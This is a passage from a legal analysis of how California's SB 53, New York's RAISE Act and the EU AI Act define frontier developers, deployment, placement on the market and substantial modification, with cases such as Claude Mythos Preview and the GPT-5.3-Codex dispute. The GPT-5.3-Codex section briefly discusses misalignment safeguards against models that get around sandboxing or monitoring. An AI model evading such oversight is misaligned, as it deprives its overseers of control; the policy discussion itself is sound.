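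A spin-off is less clear, since neither state defines control. American securities rules describe affiliates in nearly the same words and define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, through shares, contract or other means. If courts borrow that definition, a parent that sells most of its shares but keeps the right to choose the directors remains an affiliate. A parent that keeps 30 percent of the shares and an ordinary license to use the model probably isn't one. If the separation takes place in October, the spin-off can also argue the following year that the parent is no longer one of "its affiliates", while the state can answer that the parent was one for most of the year that counts.

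Two of the world's largest companies could set up a joint venture in which each holds half the shares and neither can decide anything alone. New York lists joint ventures as persons, and a joint venture with its own legal form is presumably one in California too. The venture would be a frontier developer if it trained a large enough model. But if neither parent controls it, neither parent's revenue counts, and it could fall below the $500 million revenue threshold. The state could argue that the two parents control it together. The statutes don't mention joint control, so much would depend on the shareholders' agreement. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider in a consortium is usually the coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself.

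A cloud company that owns a minority stake in a laboratory and supplies its chips is probably not a frontier developer, because the laboratory is the one that trains the model. Whether the investor is an affiliate again depends on control. Twenty percent of the shares wouldn't normally be enough, but the laboratory may be unable to train anything without the investor's chips, and a contract that lets the investor approve each large training run could amount to control. Affiliate status doesn't change the tier of OpenAI or Anthropic, since each has far more than $500 million in revenue of its own, but an investor's revenue could make a young laboratory a large frontier developer.

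The American definitions cover foreign developers as well as domestic ones, since they don't mention where a developer is based. Enforcing the law against foreign developers can be harder. A state court needs some connection between the company and the state, and collecting a penalty from a company with no American office or assets may be impossible. The facts needed to apply the definitions can also be hard to obtain. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, publishes its revenue, but Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, points out that the company did not disclose how much computation it used to train Qwen.

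Under New York law, a foreign government is not a "person", so it can't be an affiliate and its tax income doesn't count. But two companies controlled by the same government can be affiliates of each other, so a state-owned laboratory with no sales might have to count the revenue of an oil company owned by the same government.

The EU's rules apply wherever the provider is established, and a provider outside the Union must appoint a representative inside it. The Commission's guidelines cover a foreign developer that supplies its model only to another foreign company, which builds it into a product and sells the product in Europe. The developer is still the provider unless it has excluded the European market "in a clear and unequivocal way", in which case the company selling the product becomes the provider. A contract clause therefore can't remove the duties, but it can shift them to a company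 that may know little about how the model was made.

### A model that two companies trained

Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes its weights. A second company downloads the model and trains it further with 3 × 10^25 operations, mostly on programming and computer security. The total, 1.1 × 10^26, is above the American threshold.

The finished model is a frontier model on the more natural reading of the counting rule. The total includes "the original training run", and the text doesn't expressly require the same company to have carried it out. The term "the developer" appears in the rule only in connection with later modifications.

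A frontier developer is harder to find. The first company's own model is below the threshold, and the company had no part in the later training. The second company completed a frontier model but used only 3 × 10^25 operations, and the definition requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26. On this reading, the model is a frontier model under California and New York law, but neither company is a frontier developer. Nobody has to publish a transparency report, report an incident or protect a whistleblower, even if the second company has billions of dollars in revenue.

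Commentators disagree about whether a company that fine-tunes another company's model must count the computation used to train the base model. Out of Control reads the clause as referring only to the developer's own computation, and concludes that a large company can stay outside the act by licensing another company's base model and customizing it. A reader replied below the post that the counting rule includes the original training run, so a company that fine-tunes a model should have to count it. Curl also thinks the act seems to include the base model's computation. He gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively and might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning it for customer service.

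The wider reading has some support in the text. The developer definition refers to the specifications in the subdivision that defines a frontier model, and that subdivision contains the counting rule. A company arguably "uses" all the computation in a model when it builds on the weights. The instruction to construe California's act liberally also supports this reading.

But Curl's argument addresses only the counting rule, which determines what goes into a model's total. It doesn't explain the developer definition, which specifies who must have used the computation. If everyone who trained a frontier model were automatically a frontier developer, the words "the person has used" would add nothing. A defender of the wider reading could reply that the clause is meant for unfinished models, which have no final total yet, but that explains "intends to use" better than it explains "has used".

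The legislative history also favors the narrow reading. The vetoed SB 1047 had an express rule for fine-tuning, as shown in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, and the legislature left such a rule out of SB 53. But the SB 1047 rule covered only fine-tuned versions of models already under the bill, so it wouldn't have covered this one.

The wider reading would also produce odd results, because it sets no minimum for a company's own computation. If a base model had already used more than 10^26 operations, a hotel chain that fine-tuned it for a few hours could become a large frontier developer and have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The chain might not know this, since the base model's total could be secret and outside estimates are rough. Under the narrow reading, a company needs to know only its own computation.

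The text therefore better supports the narrow reading, and a company could rely on that reading in good faith. A court could still prefer the wider one in a case like this, where the second company did more than a quarter of the training and gave the model its most dangerous skills.

Dividing the training between two companies is more troubling if they plan it in advance. Suppose a parent has one subsidiary do the first 8 × 10^25 operations and another do the remaining 3 × 10^25. The statutes add affiliates' revenue together but have no similar rule for their computation. In New York, the two subsidiaries are plainly a "group of persons acting in concert", and the group has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations. California would have to argue that the parent is the real developer or that "person" includes the whole group. A judge would probably be sympathetic to California, but the company would have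 gained a possible defense while giving up very little. New York's phrase doesn't help with the original example, because downloading a stranger's published weights isn't acting in concert.

Curl proposes counting the whole total but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, so that Google would be covered and Airbnb would not. This would exclude the hotel chain, but companies could dispute what "substantial" means. Curl also suggests that California's Department of Technology could make the change, but the department can only recommend it.

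Out of Control raises the opposite worry, that if the first company's base model were already a frontier model, the company might have to publish a new report each time a stranger modified it. The newsletter called for a sentence in the act to rule this out, but the final text doesn't have one. The risk seems small, since the report is due when a developer deploys a modified version, and the first company deploys nothing when someone else changes its model.

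### The EU's one-third rule

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A third of the original model's 8 × 10^25 is about 2.67 × 10^25, and the second company used 3 × 10^25, so it is a provider.

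The original model is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. If it is in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The second company must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties, but its technical documentation needs to cover only the modification. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the original provider may have duties too. The EU could therefore hold two companies responsible in a case where California holds none.

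The rule doesn't apply to the original provider or to anyone working on its behalf, because their additions count as part of the same model. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service, the Commission would look at who controls the weights, usually the provider.

If a modifier doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, a fixed limit applies instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is an eighth of the limit in this example. A company planning to add 10^25 operations would be a provider if it knew nothing about the base model, but not if it had a good estimate. This gives companies a useful incentive to find out the original total, but also an incentive to estimate it high. If the second company estimated the original total at 9.5 × 10^25, it would be within the 30 percent margin that the Commission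 allows. The one-third limit would then rise to about 3.2 × 10^25, and the company would no longer meet the indicative test, even though it had done nothing differently.

One third is also a generous allowance, more than twice the 15 percent that Pistillo and Villalobos suggested for fine-tuning. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently exceed this limit and calls the rule mainly forward-looking. If three companies in turn each added just under a third to the computation used for the model they received, the last version would have taken almost 2.4 times the original computation, yet none of the three would have reached the limit. The Commission could still find that one of them had significantly changed the model, because the limit is only indicative. But it would first have to notice the model, and a company that considers itself below the limit has no reason to notify the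 Commission.

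## Deployment and placing on the market

A frontier developer can train a frontier model and use it for years without publishing a transparency report about it, because California and New York require that report only when the developer deploys the model. Duties under EU law depend instead on placing the model on the market. These two terms determine whether a company could open a model to the public as an "experimental" release weeks before publishing a model card, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

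### "Deploy" in California and New York

In AGORA's text of SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it gives a third party access to the model for one of four activities: copying, modification, use, and combination with other software. The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". New York's definition, as published on the New York State Senate website, has the same wording.

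A developer can make a model available to a single recipient, without charging for it, advertising it or opening it to the public. Making a model available implies some action by the developer, so a theft of the weights isn't a deployment. Neither act defines "third party". The term clearly covers customers and excludes the developer's own employees, but contractors and sister companies are harder to classify.

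Any one of the four activities is enough. "Use" covers typing into a chat window, "copying" covers downloading the weights, "modification" covers fine-tuning, and "combination with other software" covers another company building the model into its product. The list seems to cover nearly every way to benefit from a model, so this part of the definition leaves little room for narrowing.

The exception leaves the developer more room because it depends on the developer's purpose in giving access, which the developer can describe as it likes. The word "primary" also allows for a second purpose, such as earning money. A court would presumably look at what the developer did: how many people it gave access to, whether they had to report their findings, what they paid, and how it advertised the release. The exception also covers only work on the frontier model itself, so it does not cover giving customers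 access to develop apps with the model.

Only the duty to publish a transparency report depends on deployment. A large frontier developer's framework must cover all its frontier models, including those it has not deployed. The ban on materially false statements and the duty to report critical safety incidents also apply before deployment, and California's incident form must include a field for whether the incident involved internal use.

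A company that avoids deploying a model therefore has one fewer document to produce, but it is the only document about a particular model that either act requires the company to publish. Frameworks are public but general, and both states exempt reports on incidents and internal use from their public-records laws.

### New York's wider verbs

New York adds a geographic limit that California's act doesn't have. Section 1425 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* confines the law to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Any one of the three is enough. For example, the act would cover a model that a company trained in Texas and never released if the company's own analysts ran it on machines in a Manhattan office.

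The act doesn't define "operating", and a model can run on chips in one state for a user in another. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, uses "operated" instead, which suggests a person running the model, whereas the statute's word describes what the model is doing. New York could therefore argue that an AI agent started in California is operating partly in New York when it logs in to a New York company's servers, but the question is open.

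These verbs don't extend the duty to publish a transparency report, which still depends on "deploying" a model under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. If the company in the Manhattan example is a large frontier developer, it must have a framework and report incidents, but it doesn't have to publish a transparency report.

Under New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer also may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" even partly in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, its addresses and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, or did in the previous five years, while a publicly traded one lists only owners of at least 50 percent. The company must renew the statement every two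 years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. It must also pay a share of the state's cost of administering the act.

Developing the model in New York is enough to trigger the duty to file a statement, so a company can't avoid it by calling a release a test. The duty also covers a model released years earlier if the company still operates it in the state. The statement isn't a license, since nothing in the section lets the state reject a company because its models are dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

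Through a drafting error, the penalty clause applies to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. A company could argue that the clause penalizes nobody, but a court would almost certainly read the term as a large frontier developer's frontier model.

Section 1426 exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium. A university that sold access to a frontier model would lose the exemption for that activity. California has no such exemption, so a New York university that published a frontier model as part of its research might have to file a report in California but not in New York.

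### Placing on the market in the EU

Under the AI Act, a company makes a model available on the market when it supplies the model "for distribution or use on the Union market" as part of its commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. It places the model on the market the first time it does this. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July amendments changed neither definition.

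The AI Act also defines a "deployer" as a person or organization that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. This differs from the American use of "deploy". If OpenAI sells a chatbot to a bank in Frankfurt, OpenAI has deployed the model in California's sense and made it available on the market in the EU's sense. The bank, which only uses the chatbot, is the deployer under the AI Act.

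The EU's term requires a link to the Union market and a commercial activity, neither of which California requires. The EU's term covers a company that offers a free product in the course of its business, but it may not cover a hobbyist who gives a model away.

ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* gives four examples of how a provider can place a model on the market: through software libraries, application programming interfaces (APIs, which let other programs use the model), direct downloads and physical copies. The European Commission's guidelines add cloud services, web chatbots, mobile apps and copies on a customer's own infrastructure. The example of the customer's infrastructure suggests that a private sale to one company can be enough. The Commission still wants to assess each case on its facts.

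Three provisions protect research. The definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before that point, but not "testing in real world conditions". Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put to use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research.

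The first two exclusions end when a provider places the model on the market, so the provider can't use them to show that it hasn't done so. Google was supplying Gemini 2.5 Pro to people in Europe, and the Commission would have had to consider that even if Google had called the model a prototype.

The exclusion for scientific research has no such end point, but it does not apply to a model that also has another purpose, whereas California's exception allows one. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that the exclusion covers very little of what AI companies do. The Act contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research but defines neither, so Apollo borrows from the EU's chemicals law, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions at laboratory scale. On that reading, the exclusion could cover a model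 that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it, but would not cover a model that helps to build the company's next product. Apollo concedes that the Commission could choose a wider meaning that includes very large research projects.

A provider's internal use of its own model can also count as placing it on the market. Recital 97 exempts "purely internal processes" only if they aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The guidelines list essential internal processes among their examples of placement. The recital's next sentence adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". That could mean that the exemption never covers these models, or only that their providers owe the duties once the models are on the market. A recital helps courts interpret an article but can't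 create a duty of its own, and Apollo calls the question open.

A provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends, but a company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market. A company could say that it hasn't decided whether to release the model in Europe, so it isn't yet a provider and has nothing to notify. The Commission would answer that this makes early notification almost pointless, since no provider would ever have to give it before release. I think the Commission is right about the rule's purpose, but the wording better supports the company.

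### Experimental releases and paid betas

No court or regulator appears to have decided how these definitions apply to the seven kinds of access in the table. The table gives the most likely result for each, assuming that the model and the company meet the other definitions and, for New York, that there is some link to the state.

| Kind of access | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Free public release labeled experimental | Deployed | Placed on the market |
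| Paid beta | Deployed, unless customers mainly test the model | Placed on the market |
| Access for selected partners | Deployed, if they use it for their own work | Placed on the market, if the supply reaches the Union market |
| Pre-release access for outside evaluators | Not deployed | Probably not placed |
| Use by an affiliate's staff | Open | Open |
| Published weights | Deployed | Placed on the market, if the activity is commercial |
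| Product built on an undisclosed model | Deployed if customers direct the model, otherwise doubtful | Placed on the market |

Calling Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" would not have delayed the report under California's law. Google's explanation could easily be restated to fit the wording of the American exception, since a lawyer could call collecting feedback to improve a model "developing" it. But companies also learn from the users of finished products, so if collecting feedback were enough, hardly any AI product would count as deployed. Google also gave the model to anyone with an account, and most of those people wanted help with their own tasks. The label wouldn't have helped in the EU either, where free supply counts and there is no exception for a release made mainly to improve the model.

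The American exception is more plausible for a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Anyone can take part, but the developer supplies the model mainly to find out how good it is. The exception would be harder to claim if the developer left the model on the site for months after it had enough votes, or if visitors could use it for long pieces of work. In Europe, the developer would have to argue that it was only testing the model before release. The Commission could reply that anonymous members of the public asking real questions are testing it in real-world conditions.

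Payment makes the exception harder to use, because a customer who pays for a beta usually wants to get work done. It isn't decisive, since the text doesn't mention money and a developer might charge testers to cover its computing costs. If a developer admits 20 companies, forbids them to use the model in their own products, and requires a weekly report on its faults, the exception probably applies, and it should. If the developer instead admits 20,000 companies and just calls them testers in its terms, the exception does not apply, because the label doesn't change how they use the model.

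A free trial for a prospective buyer is harder to classify. The buyer is evaluating the model to decide whether to pay for it, but the developer gives access mainly to make a sale. The better reading of "primary purpose" is that it means the developer's purpose. A company could credibly argue that the buyer's purpose counts instead, so this is one of the points on which a regulator's guidance would help.

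Even if the exception applies, it usually only delays the report, which becomes due when the developer releases the model more widely. The delay can still matter, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the developer never releases the model beyond a limited group of users, the report never becomes due.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic decided not to release it to the public and instead gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in widely used software. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, access went to 12 named American companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and to 40 organizations that Anthropic didn't name.

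If Mythos Preview was trained with more than 10^26 operations, Anthropic deployed it under California's definition when it gave the model to third parties, including Apple and Microsoft, for use. Anthropic no doubt learned from their experience, but the announced purpose was to secure software, not to evaluate Mythos. Calling the release a "preview" or "restricted" doesn't stop it from being a deployment, because the definition sets no minimum number of recipients. The classification had no practical effect, since Anthropic published a system card anyway, as CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* describes, and under SB 53 a system card can serve as the transparency report. New York's act wasn't yet in force, but if it had been, one partner using the model in New York would have been enough to bring Mythos within section 1425.

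The EU's position was much less clear. Laura Caroli, a researcher who had helped draft the AI Act, said that Europe had been sidelined because the model wasn't on the market there. If so, the reason was the partners' location rather than their small number. Nobody outside Anthropic could check whether the 40 unnamed organizations included a European one. It is also unclear whether Anthropic would be supplying the model for use on the Union market if Microsoft signed a contract in the United States and its engineers in Dublin used the model. The guidelines don't cover that case.

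CMS also considered the argument that the Act covers foreign companies if the output of their AI system "is used in the Union", for instance if someone used Mythos to attack computers in Europe. But that clause is about AI systems, so it would not trigger the duties for general-purpose models. Another argument it considered was that Anthropic could probably rely on the exclusion for testing before release, because Project Glasswing was probably not real-world testing. I find this hard to accept, because the partners were looking for real flaws in software that people depend on. They were either testing Mythos in real-world conditions or simply using it, and the exclusion covers neither.

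The Commission didn't commit to a reading of "placing on the market". Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said at first that it was examining the implications under EU law. On April 17, as reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*, he referred to a duty to deal with risks from "a service that may or may not be offered in Europe". He derived this duty from the Code of Practice, which Anthropic had signed voluntarily, so we can infer little from it about a company that hasn't signed.

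In June, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Project Glasswing. That would be supply within the Union, though Anthropic could argue that giving a public agency a model to test is not a commercial activity. Soon afterwards the company publicly released Fable 5, which CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) describes as a version of Mythos with guardrails. If the two share a large pre-training run, the Commission would treat them as one model. Offering Fable 5 in Europe would then have placed that model on the market, and the argument about selected partners would matter much less. A company that never follows a restricted release with a public one could still use that argument.

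### Evaluators and affiliates

The American exception most obviously covers access for outside evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, and giving the institute the model solely for that purpose would not have been a deployment. The exception doesn't require evaluators to be independent, qualified or unpaid, so a developer can easily get outside help before release. But a developer could also call ordinary customers "evaluation partners". The exception shouldn't cover those customers if they spend their time using the model for their own business.

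Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act normally exempts testing before release. An evaluation in which the model can act on the open internet may lose that exemption because it takes place in real-world conditions. Losing the exemption wouldn't automatically mean that the developer had placed the model on the market. The Commission would still have to show that the developer had supplied the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity.

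Use by an affiliate is the most uncertain case. Suppose a laboratory trains a frontier model and lets 50,000 employees of its parent company use it in their daily work. The laboratory can argue that the group is one business and that a third party is someone outside it, while the state can argue that the parent is a separate legal person. The legislature defined "affiliate" and used the term in the revenue test, so it could easily have expressly excluded affiliates from "third party" or included them, but it did neither.

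California's instruction to construe the act liberally favors the state. The laboratory's best reply is that the act already deals with internal use separately, through confidential summaries. Neither reading is clearly wrong, and a company could adopt the narrower one without changing what it does.

Corporate control can have opposite effects under the two definitions. If the parent controls the laboratory, the parent's revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold, but the laboratory can argue that sharing the model with the parent isn't a deployment. If the parent gives up control, its revenue may no longer count, but it becomes a third party. A group can't easily exclude the parent's revenue and also share the model with the parent without deploying it, unless a court accepts that neither parent of a joint venture controls it and that neither is a third party.

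The EU's texts don't settle the matter either. For doubtful cases, the guidelines refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, whose test is a transfer between separate legal or natural persons. By that test, an American parent could place a model on the market by supplying it to its Irish subsidiary. The company would object that a model that never leaves the group hasn't reached a market. Even if it won that argument, the use might count as an essential internal process.

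### Published weights and undisclosed models

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest form of deployment, since anyone can then use, modify and copy the model. This is so even if the developer says it published them so that a community of programmers could help develop the model, because the definition of "deploy" expressly includes making a model available for "modification". That word would mean very little if the exception for developing or evaluating a model covered every invitation to modify one. A "research only" license doesn't bring the release under the exception either, because research that uses a model is not the same as developing or evaluating it.

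The EU's guidelines list uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market. A noncommercial publisher, such as a university, may have an argument against this that a company lacks. A company might instead forbid use in the EU in its license but leave the download open to everyone. The guidelines let a foreign developer exclude the EU market when it supplies another company, but they don't address a public download that anyone in Europe can complete despite the license.

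The last case is a product that runs on a model its developer hasn't announced. Suppose a company puts a new frontier model behind its email assistant and tells customers only that the assistant has improved. The company could argue that it has made the assistant available but not the model. This argument is weak if the model answers requests that customers type, because they are then using the model, whether or not they know it, and the definition doesn't require a name, a launch or a separate product.

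The argument that a model has not been deployed is stronger when the model works in the background. When a bank card company uses its own frontier model to look for fraud, its customers benefit from the model but never direct it, so it is hard to argue that they have it "for use". That may not be a deployment in California, but it is probably a placement on the market in the EU, because detecting fraud is arguably essential to the service and the decision to block a card may affect the customer's rights. Recital 97 also settles the case of the email assistant, since a provider that builds its own model into a system and offers that system on the market has placed the model on the market too.

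Secrecy thus gives the maker of the email assistant no legal defense, but it makes a violation hard to notice. Journalists could ask Google about the missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro because they knew the model existed. If a company doesn't disclose a model, only its own staff may know that a report is due.

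## Terms the laws leave to the developer

Developers usually keep changing a model after they release it, by training it further, connecting it to new tools, or replacing it with an improved version under the same name. California and New York require a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but neither state defines the phrase. Instead, each large frontier developer must describe in its frontier AI framework how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified.

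The developer also sets its own risk thresholds in the framework, which it can rewrite later. It can therefore narrow some of its duties by drafting a definition that suits it.

### What the statutes leave open

Section 22757.12(a)(6) of SB 53 (AGORA's text) requires the framework to cover how the developer "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough" to need a new report. The act sets no measure or minimum, so a developer could use a gain on certain tests, an amount of extra training, or the judgment of an internal committee.

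The developer can also choose what to compare a new version with, which may matter more than the size of the change. Suppose a framework treats a modification as substantial if the model's success rate on simulated cyberattacks is at least ten percentage points higher than the previous version's. If monthly updates each added four points, the rate could rise from 40 to 64 percent in six months without a new report. If the developer instead compared each update with the last version that had a report, the third update would need one.

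There is a good argument that a developer's framework doesn't settle what counts as a "substantially modified" model. Every frontier developer must report on such a model, but only the large ones need a framework. A court would have to give the phrase its ordinary meaning for a smaller developer, and it would be odd if the same words required less of a larger one. On this reading, a framework shows how a company applies the legal standard but can't lower it. The company could reply that the legislature is unlikely to have asked for its method and then judged the result by a different one. California's rule of liberal construction favors the state, but a company that had followed its published method would have a credible defense.

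Developers have more freedom over risk thresholds. The act sets the scale of harm that makes a risk catastrophic at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. But the developer decides how capable a model must be to pose such a risk. Two companies can set very different thresholds for the same danger, and either can set its threshold just above the capability it expects its next model to reach.

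The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and mitigations when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The act doesn't define "extensively", so a company could claim that 200 researchers running a model day and night is not yet extensive use.

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and can change it at any time. After a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't define that term either, as DLA Piper (2025) points out. Nor does it make clear which version binds the company before publication. A developer could relax a threshold on June 1, release a model on June 2 that it couldn't have released under the old threshold, and publish the change on July 1. The state could argue that a company must comply with the framework on its website until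 it posts a new one. The company would answer that this reading makes the 30-day period pointless. The state's reading fits the act's aim better, but the wording doesn't settle the question.

New York's section 1421, as printed by Public.Law, uses the same words as California's law for substantial modification, thresholds, extensive internal use and the 30-day justification. But California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. A promise to update reports when appropriate may describe an approach, but it is not detailed, so New York could reject a vague framework that California might have to accept.

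### What limits this freedom

Because frameworks are public, anyone can compare them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says one benefit of such comparisons is that they show what is feasible. If one company publishes a measurable threshold, its competitors can't easily claim that writing one is impossible. A developer may redact its framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

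A large frontier developer must also "implement" and "comply with" its framework. If it promises more than the law otherwise requires, it must keep that promise for as long as the promise remains in the framework.

Both states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with the framework. Good-faith statements are exempt only if they were also "reasonable under the circumstances". The exception covers only statements. If a company reasonably misreads its framework and wrongly announces that it has complied, the announcement may be lawful, but the company has still broken the duty to comply.

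None of these limits requires the framework to be strict. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five leading companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear decision authority. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it implements SB 53.

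### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had been in force for five weeks when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in early February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that this was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's main tests.

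A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cybersecurity capability. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from causing harm on its own, rather than from helping a malicious user. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put them in place and had therefore violated SB 53, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

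OpenAI based its defense on the description of risks in the column next to the safeguards. One sentence there, about models that could get around the company's sandboxing or monitoring, begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI wrote in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

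The Midas Project's reading is closer to the text. The entry on misalignment safeguards has one condition, large-scale internal deployment, and doesn't mention autonomy. The entry above it applies only to external deployment, so the drafters evidently knew how to limit a safeguard. The framework has a separate table for long-range autonomy, which already calls for a misalignment report if a model has a High capability in any tracked category. If the cybersecurity entry applied only to autonomous models, it would add very little to that requirement. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him.

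OpenAI's reading still has some support in the framework, which has staff choose safeguards by asking how the associated risk could come about. In that row, only the risk that mentions autonomy clearly involves a model working against OpenAI's controls. The framework also accepts a lack of autonomous capability as one possible argument that a model is safe from misalignment. Even on the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI might have met the requirement by documenting that argument in a safeguards report.

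The evidence for such an argument was thin. OpenAI admitted it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. Its own simulated cyberattacks had suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers had seen the model make progress over tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a test set from the security company Irregular. OpenAI's spokesperson said internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result of the substitute tests.

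OpenAI assumed the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out. It also lacked a reliable way to rule out long-range autonomy, but assumed the model did not have it. The choice mattered because OpenAI conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which was not in real time, would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

California's Attorney General did not say which reading was right. A representative told Nolan the office was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny investigations. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

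A lawsuit would first have had to establish that GPT-5.3-Codex was a frontier model, meaning that it was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Outsiders can't tell whether it was, because the system card gives no training total. The state would also have had to show that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legally required framework in February, not just a voluntary policy. If it was, the good-faith exception might have protected OpenAI's statements about compliance, since the company disclosed its interpretation in the system card. The exception would not have excused a failure to put required safeguards in place.

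### How published frameworks treat modified models

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework for the EU. The document does not contain the phrase "substantially modified". The nearest equivalent is a passage on updating "model reports", which OpenAI equates with California's transparency reports.

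For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI also says, in a passage not limited to the EU, that it "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, partly to decide whether the report needs an update.

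These passages probably do not satisfy SB 53, although OpenAI could argue that together they describe how it identifies a substantial modification. The one real criterion covers only models under EU law, and the passage that could apply in California gives OpenAI an option rather than a rule. The passages are even less likely to meet New York's requirement, from January, to describe the method "in detail".

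The Preparedness Framework has a different test because it determines which models OpenAI must evaluate, not when OpenAI must publish a report. It covers updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" and major changes in how people can use a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. An update falls outside the framework if an existing safeguards report already addresses its risks. That exclusion may be a sensible way to avoid repeating tests, but it would be a poor definition of substantial modification, because a model could change a great deal and still have its risks covered by the old safeguards report.

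The 2025 version of Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy called for a comprehensive new assessment at either of two numerical thresholds, a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training computation adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Outsiders would still have needed Anthropic's figures to check the first. The second would have covered a model that improved through many small updates, which a test based on the size of each update could miss.

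Anthropic also separates its legal framework from its voluntary policy. When it published its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, it said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might go beyond the law or differ from it. The policy changes often, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July.

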